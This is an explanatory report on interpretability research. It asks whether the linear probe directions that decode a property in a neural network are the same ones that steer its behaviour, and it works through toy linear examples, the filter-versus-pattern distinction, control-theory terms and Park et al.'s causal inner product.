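# Whether interpretability and controllability come from the same internal structure in neural networks

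## What it means to explain a network and to control it

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers look for properties in those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or which city a sentence is about. Many of the same researchers also change the numbers while the network runs, in order to change its output. It remains an open question whether the place where a network holds a property is also the place to alter it, and the answer depends a good deal on what "place" means.

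Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the supposition directly in three open language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They paired questions from TruthfulQA, a test that invites popular misconceptions, with true and false answers. For each text, they recorded the list of numbers the model computed at the last word, a little before the middle of the network. From these lists they calculated a single vector that separates true answers from false ones. To read with this vector, they multiplied it entry by entry with a new list and summed the products to get a score. On answers not used to calculate the vector, a random true answer outscored a random false one 96 to 98 percent of the time.

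Sadeghi and Becker then added the best reading vector to the model's activations and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the true answer. It shifted only 21 to 64 percent as far as it did under a cruder vector, the difference between the average activations for true answers and for false ones. Both vectors disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But for positive and negative sentiment in Yelp reviews, the best reading vector steered about as well as the cruder one, although Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of this result to a mismatch between the texts they used for reading and those they used for steering.

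So a vector that can be used to read a property almost perfectly may change behaviour a lot or only a little. Understanding why requires knowing what the numbers are.

### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which refines them. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2-2B, a small model with 26 layers, in which each activation holds 2,304 numbers. One can picture such an activation as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space, considered without its length.

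Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the activation. Each adds its result to what is already there. If x is the activation entering a layer, the update has two steps, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in this form after leaving out some rescaling:

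x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the design is additive, a vector that a researcher adds to the stream enters the later layers in the same way as the network's own contributions.

After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a prediction. It has one *unembedding vector* for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product (the multiply-and-sum operation above) of its unembedding vector with the final activation. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. If h is the final activation and u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, the probability of t is exp(h·u_t) divided by the sum of exp(h·u_s) over all tokens s.

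At this final step, adding a vector v to h raises the score of token t by v·u_t. A vector added earlier in the network passes through every remaining block, and because those blocks are not linear, we can only determine its effect on the output by experiment.

### Tools for reading and tools for changing

The standard tool for reading a network is the *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from the network's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and training sets the weight vector w and the offset b. The direction of w is the probe's *read direction*. If the probe predicts the property on inputs outside its training set, the property is *decodable*. Running a probe does not change the network's computation.

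Three kinds of intervention alter the computation. One is to add a *steering vector* v to the activations h while the network runs, so that h becomes h + av for some strength a. Researchers commonly build v from the difference between activations under contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes. A behaviour is *steerable* if changing the activations changes it as intended, without general damage to the output. That last condition is needed because a hard enough push in almost any direction will change something. A change in anything other than the target property is an *off-target effect*. Galeone and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by also testing 100 random directions of the same length as theirs.

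Ablation removes part of a network's activation. To remove a single direction v of length one, a researcher replaces the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, which deletes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Coarser versions set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input; *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several of these. If performance then drops, the network needed what was removed, or at least could not immediately replace it.

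In *activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), researchers replace an activation with the one the network computed for a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the model on a parallel prompt about the Eiffel Tower, copies the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower", and places it at the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model now predicts "Paris", so in that setting the copied activation carried enough information to switch the city.

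The same example shows that reading an activation can come close to identifying its effect without matching it. When Lincroft and colleagues compared the copied activation directly with the unembedding vectors, a technique known as the logit lens, the top-ranked token was "France", and "Paris" came third.

Patching also has an advantage over steering as evidence, because it inserts an activation the network produced on some input, whereas h + av may be an activation that no ordinary input would produce.

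### Four claims that run together

When a paper reports that a model "represents" honesty or sentiment, readers may take away any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. For a given model, layer, property and distribution of inputs, the property is linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b exist for which Wh + b predicts it with an average error below a chosen tolerance, where h is the layer's activation vector. The definition doesn't include the network's output, so a property could satisfy it without affecting anything the model does afterwards.

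A stronger claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its later computation depends on the information to produce the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish use from decodability and stress that probing alone cannot establish use. Their condition for use is that a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output.

That condition already depends on another claim, that changing the property changes behaviour in the intended way. But using a property is different from being controllable through it. A network might use a property through several parallel routes, so altering one of them would have little effect even though the property is in constant use. A steering vector might also push the output along a route that is barely active on ordinary inputs, which would give control without revealing much about normal operation.

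The last claim, that one internal object accounts for the other three, does not follow from them. A researcher could decode a property with one direction, damage performance by ablating a second, and steer with a third, yet have no evidence that these directions are aspects of the same object.

An early experiment shows that the separation occurs in practice. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, to extract directions for this difference from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B by several methods. They measured how well each direction identified the more pleasant scenario. They also had the model continue 250 unfinished scenarios, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the continuation was more positive when the direction was added. Finally, they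 ablated the direction and checked whether accuracy fell.

The direction found by logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, detected sentiment most accurately, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Choosing a direction by accuracy alone would therefore have selected one that was nearly useless for control. A direction built from differences between prompts worked well for both detection and steering, yet removing it caused no noticeable loss. The difference between the two class averages did best across all the tests. These results cover only one property in one model, with sentiment used as a proxy for pleasantness, and removing a direction may cause no loss simply because the network also stores the information elsewhere.

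### Three readings of "the same structure"

When reading and steering both work for some property, do they rely on the same structure? "The same structure" could mean the same vector, the same subspace or surface, or the same variable in the network's computation.

Under the strictest interpretation of "same structure," the read direction and the steering vector are the same vector. This is also the easiest interpretation to test, by checking whether the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. But a property rarely has a unique read direction, so the test has no definite answer until someone specifies which one to use. Galeone and colleagues built two directions for telling real entities from invented ones, one from averaged activations and the other from unembedding vectors. Both separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11, which puts them about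 83 degrees apart.

How well a direction predicts a property depends on the gap between activations from inputs with and without the property, relative to the spread within each group. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that a direction can predict a property almost perfectly even when the gap is small, as long as the spread within each group is even smaller. Later layers may not respond to such a small difference.

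On a looser reading, the two vectors may differ as long as both belong to one larger object, such as a plane or a curve. The usual example is the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle, according to findings collected by Lee and colleagues. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later". But the same circle could be used both to identify which day an activation represents and to change that day.

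For explanation, the most important sense in which reading and control can share a structure is that they involve the same variable, meaning a quantity on which the network's later steps depend, such as the city that a sentence is about. This holds if the probe tracks the same quantity that the intervention sets, even if they use different vectors. Researchers can look for such a variable by patching only part of an activation. They choose a subspace and replace the activation's values there with those from another input, leaving the rest unchanged. In symbols, h becomes h + P(h′ − h), where h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other input, and P is the projection onto the subspace. If the subspace holds the variable "city", the output should change to match the other input's city and otherwise stay the same.

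A thought experiment from Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, shows how the answers can split. Imagine a layer that does nothing except add to each token's activation a transformed copy of the previous token's activation:

new activation = (current token) + A(previous token)

Here A is a matrix that rotates vectors far from their original directions. Let v be the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, toxicity in the current word lies along v, and toxicity in the previous word lies along Av, which is typically nearly perpendicular to v. Suppose we train a probe on the final token of many prompts that each end in a harmless function word. The probe will learn Av, because the toxicity lies along it, and may perform very well. But the best vector to subtract to make the model's next word less toxic is probably a mixture c₁v +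 c₂Av, with more weight on the current word's direction, v.

The reading vector and the steering vector therefore differ, but both lie in the same subspace, the plane through v and Av. The probe tracks the toxicity of the previous word, while the intervention works largely through the toxicity of the current one. These are the same variable under the broad label "toxicity", but an explanation of how the network computes its next word has to distinguish them. Wattenberg and Viégas offer the example as a plausibility argument and do not claim to have found such a layer in a real model.

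A vector can also detect and control a behavior without showing what causes it earlier in the network. Galeone and colleagues found one vector that both detected and reversed Gemma 2-2B's habit of wrapping data output in code fences. The vector was the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two competing first tokens, and they added it in the last few layers. On the strict reading, this is a clear case of interpretability and controllability coming from the same structure. But a vector of this kind is tied to the two tokens' scores by construction, so its success leaves open which earlier variable, perhaps some trace of the prompt's instructions, determines the choice between them.

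### Where the expectation of sameness came from

Much of the expectation that reading and control go together comes from Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 used the name "representation engineering" for a programme that combines the two. Representation reading finds a vector for a concept, and representation control applies that vector to the network. The expectation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode properties as directions. If they do, it is natural to expect that a direction used to measure a property can also be used to change it.

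Their best-known demonstration concerned honesty. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, recorded its activations in both conditions, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. This vector distinguished the two conditions with more than 90 percent accuracy on new examples. When they added it to the model's activations, the model answered honestly in every case they tried, including one where the prompt told it to lie. When they subtracted it, a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States.

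Later surveys also put reading before control. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes control as a second step that uses what was learned from reading, and Zhang and colleagues organise over 200 papers into a pipeline that first locates a component and then steers it.

Zou and colleagues themselves warned in their 2023 paper that what works for reading may not work for control, and their results support this. On TruthfulQA, adding a reading vector raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.0 to 34.1 percent. A vector that they computed separately for each input, by running the model on that input with two opposing prompts, raised it to 47.9 percent.

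Later results are mixed. In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas cited four reports, including one by Zou and colleagues, in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. They called this a "predict/control discrepancy". *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared four interpretability methods as ways to control models, including probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions). All four allowed some intervention, but how well it worked varied by feature and model, and it often made the text less coherent than asking for the same change in the prompt did.

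## Reading a property and writing it in a simple linear case

The gap between predicting a behaviour and steering it arises even when an activation has only two numbers and every step is linear. This case is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Three directions for one property

Suppose that two properties of the input, with values f1 and f2, determine the activation h:

h = f1·v1 + f2·v2, where v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8)

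For example, f1 could be how positive a review is, and f2 how formal it is. If f1 rises by one and f2 stays the same, the activation moves by v1. The direction of v1 is therefore the *encoding direction* of f1, the direction in which activations move when only f1 increases.

To read f1, we need a vector w whose inner product with h equals f1 whatever the value of f2. This requires w·v1 = 1 and w·v2 = 0, and the only solution is w = (1, −0.75). If we used v1 as the probe, we would get v1·h = f1 + 0.6·f2, and a formal review would score as more positive than it is. To cancel f2, the read direction w has to be 36.9 degrees away from v1.

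Suppose a researcher uses the probe's weight vector w as a steering vector. Adding w to h raises f1 by 1.5625 and lowers f2 by 0.9375, since 1.5625·v1 − 0.9375·v2 = (1, −0.75). The review becomes more positive but also less formal. The probe for f1 does not detect this off-target effect, because we built it to ignore f2. Adding v1 instead raises f1 by exactly one and leaves f2 unchanged. In a case like this, with as many properties as dimensions, a property's read and encoding directions coincide only if its encoding vector is perpendicular to all the others.

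Let the network's output be u·h, with u = (0, 1). Of all changes to h of a given length, a change along u alters the output most, so u is the *response direction*. Since u·v1 = 0, the output does not depend on f1. Moving the activation along v1 therefore leaves the output unchanged, even though a probe recovers f1 perfectly. Adding w lowers the output by 0.75, entirely through f2. A researcher who trained a probe for f1, added its weight vector and saw the output change might wrongly conclude that the network uses f1.

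By contrast, the exact read direction for f2 is (0, 1.25), which is parallel to u, and moving the activation by v2 raises the output by 0.8. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the effect of a steering vector in language models similarly depends on which tokens score highest when it is projected through the unembedding vectors, and that a concept can be present in the activations without being aligned with the output.

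In the opposite case, a coordinate can steer the output but can't be read. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate that is zero for every input, and the output adds it in, so that u = (0, 1, 1). Adding (0, 0, 1) to the activation now raises the output by one, but no probe could learn anything from this coordinate because it never varies. A fourth coordinate that is the same for every input and that the output ignores could be used for neither probing nor steering.

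| Part of the activation | Do inputs move it? | Does the output depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| f2, along v2 | Yes | Yes | Decodable, and changing it steers the output |
| f1, along v1 | Yes | No | Decodable, but changing it has no effect |
| Third coordinate | No | Yes | Nothing to decode, but changing it steers the output |
| Fourth coordinate | No | No | Nothing to decode and no effect |

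Decoding a property depends on how inputs produce activations, while steering the output by changing that property depends on how activations produce outputs. Linear algebra doesn't require these two maps to be related. Training might relate them, since it mostly strengthens an encoding when that lowers the error on some output, but whether it does is an empirical question, and that output need not be the one a researcher wants to change.

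### Filters and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses classifiers that identify a mental state from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. The paper calls the classifier's weight vector a *filter*. A *pattern* is the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The filter is the read direction in the worked example, and the pattern corresponds to the encoding direction, with a reservation explained below.

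In the simplest example given by Haufe and colleagues, one channel records s + d, where s is the brain signal of interest and d is the heartbeat, and another channel records only d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Anyone who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would find both channels equally important, although the second contains none of it. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon using such weights to decide where to cut.

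An uninformative channel can even get more weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ by 3 in one channel and not at all in the other. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the optimal classifier puts twice as much weight on the channel whose average is the same for both classes. Using that channel raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the class label to 0.92, from 0.83 for the informative channel alone. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and its weights do not show how much a given channel contributes to each.

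Haufe and colleagues derived a formula for getting from filters to patterns. Let x be the vector of recordings, let the columns of W be the filters, and let ŝ = Wᵀx be the signals that the filters extract. Then the matrix of patterns is

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the recordings and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. For a single filter w, this reduces to a pattern proportional to Σₓw, which is the covariance between each channel and the filter's output.

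We can check the formula on the worked example. If f1 and f2 are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix of h has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by w = (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is v1. If the channels were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the filter and the pattern would point the same way, but Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

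The pattern can be misleading when properties are correlated. Suppose that positive reviews also tend to be formal, with a correlation of 0.5 between f1 and f2. The formula then gives v1 + 0.5·v2 = (1.3, 0.4), which is 17 degrees away from v1. The pattern includes whatever accompanies the property in the data, whereas the encoding direction is defined with everything else held fixed. Steering with this pattern would therefore add formality along with positivity. Taking the difference between class averages has the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is better data, such as pairs of texts that differ only in the property of interest.

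*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions for human-chosen concepts in a network's activations. Its toy experiment simulates activations as a concept signal plus a distractor. As the distractor is rotated, the filter vector moves away from the true concept direction, while the pattern vector recovers it exactly. The filter is also sensitive to regularisation (a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small) and to random seeds, particularly with little data.

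The same algebra applies to Sadeghi and Becker's comparison. Their best reading vector was proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ_W is the within-class covariance. Multiplying Σ_W⁻¹Δμ by Σ_W gives Δμ, which was their cruder but stronger steering vector. The two vectors are thus the filter and the pattern of one classifier. Sadeghi and Becker also obtained a family of vectors between these two by blending Σ_W with a covariance that is equal in all directions.

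### Two early comparisons in language models

Two of the four reports that Wattenberg and Viégas listed as predict/control discrepancies are often mentioned together, although they compare rather different things.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that encodes truth in the LLaMA-2 models, using short statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They argued that logistic regression misses this direction when the data also vary in another property whose direction is not perpendicular to it. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ, they proved that logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the direction separating the class averages. They proposed using the difference between the averages instead.

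To compare the vectors as interventions, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled translations from Spanish and asked it to label a third as TRUE or FALSE. They changed the activations at the end of the third statement, where patching had shown that information about its truth affects the answer. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse.

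In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression vector trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false. The difference of averages scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages was only slightly ahead for turning false into true, at 0.58 against 0.55, and logistic regression was ahead for turning true into false, at 0.99 against 0.89.

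Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would change its own probe's output to that of the average true statement. This scaling makes the logistic-regression vector shorter. In the worked example, the equivalent vectors have lengths 0.8 and 1. A linear network that read truth along the same direction as the probe would still respond fully to the shorter vector. The low scores therefore suggest that the later layers of the 13-billion-parameter model do not read truth the way the logistic-regression probe does, rather than that the vector was too short.

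Other results from the same experiments fit the covariance explanation less well. In the smaller model, a difference-of-averages vector from statements of the form "x is larger than y" scored 0.71 and 0.79. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" made the probe more accurate on the translations but lowered the scores to 0.26 and 0.53. A vector built from likely and unlikely text, without reference to truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this vector worked because the true translations were also the probable ones.

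The choice of vector may also matter less than these comparisons imply. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors with different directions, but the vectors tended to steer well on the same datasets.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, which infers a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, displays the inferred values and lets the user change them. They trained separate probes for reading and control, using LLaMa2Chat-13B and conversations in which language models played various users.

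The reading and control probes differed in where their activations came from. For the reading probes, the researchers appended the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the conversation and took the activation at the last token. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers the user's request. Both sets used logistic regression, so the comparison is not between a filter and a pattern.

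They then asked the model 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, while pushing its activations towards contrasting kinds of user. They counted an intervention as successful if GPT-4 could match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. Both sets of vectors moved the activations by the same distance.

| Attribute | Success with control probe | Success with reading probe | Accuracy of control probe | Accuracy of reading probe |
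|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Education | 100% | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse than the reading probes at reading but better at steering, succeeding on about 117 of the 120 questions compared with 105. This gap is much smaller than the one Marks and Tegmark found in the 13-billion-parameter model, and for socioeconomic status it is only one question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on activations from many different requests, while the reading probes were trained only on the task of naming the attribute. The control probes were also trained on activations from the kind of position where the researchers intervened.

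An intervention can pass this test and still have unwanted effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### Observability and controllability

Engineers have a much older vocabulary for the difference between reading a system and influencing it. Control theory describes a linear system by two equations:

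h_next = A·h + B·p

y = C·h

Here h is the system's internal state, p is the applied input, and y is the measured output. The system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take the state from any value to any other. It is *observable* if a record of inputs and outputs determines the starting state. For a state of n numbers, controllability requires the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B to span all n dimensions, and observability requires the same of the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. Controllability therefore depends only on A and B, and observability only on A and C, so a system can have either property without the other.

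A system is controllable exactly when the system obtained by transposing its matrices and swapping the roles of B and C is observable. Because this duality relates two different systems, it doesn't show whether the observable part of one system is also its controllable part, so it isn't evidence that reading and control share a structure.

To apply these terms to a neural network, we have to decide what counts as input and output. Suppose the input is the text and the output is the model's answer. The controllable part of the activation is then whatever the text can change, which is also where a probe could find something to decode. The observable part is whatever affects the answer, which is where steering can work. Decodability therefore corresponds to controllability and steerability to observability, the opposite of what the names suggest. With this choice of input and output, the four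 rows of the table above match the four parts into which control theory divides the state of any linear system.

If the input is the vector a researcher adds and the output is the probe's score, reading a property corresponds to observability and writing it corresponds to controllability, as most people would expect. But a researcher with full access can read and overwrite every number in the activation, which makes that layer trivially observable and controllable. It remains uncertain whether the model's behaviour will change accordingly.

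Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, address this by defining both notions in terms of behaviour. Their subject is robot models that take camera images and instructions and produce movements. A feature is any measurable attribute of what the model outputs or the robot does, such as how high it lifts an object. Their definitions are as follows:

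- A feature is *observable* at a layer if a single function of the layer's activation, averaged over tokens, gives the feature's value for every input.
- A feature is *controllable* to a target set at a layer if a single function exists that rewrites the layer's activations so that, for every input, the resulting behaviour has a feature value in the target set.

Both functions must come from a class chosen in advance. If any function were allowed, one could often make a feature controllable by overwriting the activations with those from a run that had the desired result. Buurmeijer and colleagues allow only linear probes and added vectors. They also treat the definitions as ideals that real models satisfy only to some degree.

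Their controller makes the smallest change that brings the probe's prediction into the target range. If the prediction is too low by an amount g, it adds g·w/‖w‖², where w is the probe's weight vector and ‖w‖ is its length. In the worked example with g = 1, it adds (0.64, −0.48). The reading of f1 rises by exactly one, as the method guarantees, while f2 falls by 0.6 and the output by 0.48. "Smallest" here refers to ordinary length. A different measure of length would give a different vector, and the causal inner product in the next section relies on this freedom.

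Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that observability and controllability are independent, and that their guarantee covers only the probe's prediction. They justify steering along the probe by citing language-model studies in which steering with a learned readout outperformed adding a vector without one. Steering along the probe also worked well in their robot experiments. A robot running the model π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in 14 percent of attempts without steering and 74 percent with it. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork to put in a blender, it took the banana in 52 percent of attempts without steering and 100 percent with it.

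Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, propose stricter terms. A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind as its training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, remains accurate when the researchers change the inputs the property depends on. To test *steerability*, they shift the activation along w until the probe's output matches the value that a changed input would have produced, then compare the resulting actions with those the model takes when given the changed input.

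This comparison can catch off-target effects that the probe misses. In the worked example, a real increase in f1 leaves the output unchanged, but the equivalent shift along w lowers it by 0.48, so the shift fails the test. If v1 and v2 were perpendicular, however, the shift would also leave the output unchanged, and it would pass with a perfect score even though f1 does not control the output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their terms to task progress, the fraction of a task that the robot still has to complete, again in π0.5. A probe on an early layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be exact). But when they changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, the prediction hardly changed, so the property was weakly but not strongly decodable by that probe. A probe trained on a later layer, with altered instructions among its examples, did respond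 to the change, although its R² on ordinary examples was only 0.33. Yet the robot still reached for the original object in all ten trials with a changed instruction.

Steering failed when Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the early layer's activation to represent 20 percent more progress. Probe readings at all later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They describe this negative result as narrow because they tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength. They used the probe's weight vector as the direction and did not test the corresponding pattern, Σₓw, which might have worked better.

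## The theorem that joins linear probes and steering vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues, like many others, steered with their probe's own weight vector. Training a probe determines only how to read a property, so it does not justify using the same vector to change that property. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) provides a basis for choosing a steering vector. It proves that, at the last step of a language model, certain concepts have one vector for measuring them and another for changing them, and that a suitable inner product converts one into the other.

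Their starting point was that researchers used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for three different claims:

- **Subspace:** the vectors for "woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king" and all similar pairs lie along a common line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe gives the probability that the concept takes a certain value.
- **Intervention:** adding a certain vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

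The subspace claim is the oldest, and comes from work on word vectors in 2013. The early evidence for it was fragile. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but less than 30 percent in a larger one called BATS. The other two claims correspond to reading and control, and none of the three obviously implies another.

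### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can vary while everything else stays fixed. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male⇒female, where the arrow sets which value counts as positive. They specify each concept by its *counterfactual pairs*, pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). They also assume that the output word alone reveals the concept's value.

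Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because no word can result from both changes.

### One vector to measure and another to intervene

The theorems concern only the final softmax step. As before, h is the final activation and u(y) is the unembedding vector of a word y.

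Suppose that for every counterfactual pair of a concept W, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of a single vector r. Park and colleagues call r the *unembedding representation* of W. The softmax formula then gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·u("queen") − h·u("king") = α(h·r)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. This is their Theorem 2.2. If we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a linear function of the activation, and the same direction r works for every pair that expresses the concept. So r is a read direction. It is also the response direction for these log-odds, because no other change to h of the same length alters them more.

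A trained probe may not find r. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could also pick up some information about language. r depends only on word pairs that differ in gender, so Park and colleagues suggest that it could be seen as an ideal probe.

The *embedding representation* s is the vector used to intervene on the concept W. Pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," give different probabilities for W but the same probabilities for every concept separable from it. If the difference between the final activations is a positive multiple of the same vector for every such pair, that vector is s, which this report has so far called the encoding direction.

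The two kinds of vector are linked by a lemma. If Z is any concept separable from W, then

s_W · r_W > 0 and s_W · r_Z = 0

Theorem 2.5 follows directly. Adding c·s_W to the activation changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αc(s_W·r_W), which grows with c. It doesn't change the log-odds of "roi" over "king", because that change would be a multiple of s_W·r_Z, which is zero. The steering vector therefore changes the target concept without changing the separable ones.

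The measuring vector r and the steering vector s need not point the same way. Suppose the activation has two dimensions, with r = (1, 0) for gender and r = (1, 1) for language. The steering vector for gender must be perpendicular to (1, 1) and have a positive dot product with (1, 0), so it is a positive multiple of (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the measuring vector for gender. If we steered with (1, 0) instead, we would raise the log-odds of French over English by as much as those of female over male.

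### The inner product that makes them coincide

The angle of 45 degrees depends on the coordinates, which training does not determine. We can replace every unembedding vector u with Au + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any constant vector, and every activation h with A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Each product h·u then changes by an amount that is the same for every word, which softmax cancels. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the angles between the vectors can change, so Park and colleagues see no reason to expect ordinary cosines between concept vectors to be meaningful.

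*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probe vectors into nonzero steering vectors and give matching answers in every coordinate system. When a change of coordinates turns an activation h into Bh, it turns a steering vector s into Bs, because s is a difference between activations. A probe's weight vector w becomes B⁻ᵀw, because the probe's readings must stay the same. Many changes of coordinates leave w unchanged but shear or stretch the space in other ways. A steering vector determined by w alone would have to stay the same under all of them, and only the zero vector does. An inner product supplies the extra information needed to turn w into a steering vector.

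An inner product assigns a number xᵀMy to any two vectors x and y, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary inner product uses the identity matrix. Park and colleagues call an inner product *causal* if r_WᵀMr_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are separable. Their Theorem 3.2 is that, under a causal inner product,

s_W = M r_W

up to a positive scale factor. The proof takes one step. The vector Mr_W has a positive product with r_W and a zero product with every separable r_Z, and those are the conditions that define s_W, provided there are enough concepts to leave only one such direction.

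To find M without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to

M = Cov(u)⁻¹

the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each word in the vocabulary counted once. The steering vector is then Cov(u)⁻¹r.

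Changing coordinates using A = M^½ turns the measuring vector into M^½r and the steering vector into M^(−½)s. Since s = Mr, the steering vector also equals M^½r, so one vector both measures and steers. In the model's raw coordinates, the two vectors point in the same direction only if r is an eigenvector of Cov(u), a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. So if "the same structure" means a single vector that does both jobs, the answer depends on the coordinates. In all of these coordinates, though, the measuring vectors of a full set of concepts determine the steering vectors.

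### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents text in 4,096 dimensions. They chose 27 concepts, of which 22 came from BATS, the test on which GloVe had done badly. Those 22 were mostly grammatical, such as verb⇒past tense. Four others were pairs of languages, and one was the change from common to uncommon words. They could use only words that the model stores as one token, which excluded "princess". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

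The first experiment tested whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction. Each pair's difference vector was projected onto the average difference of the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, real pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

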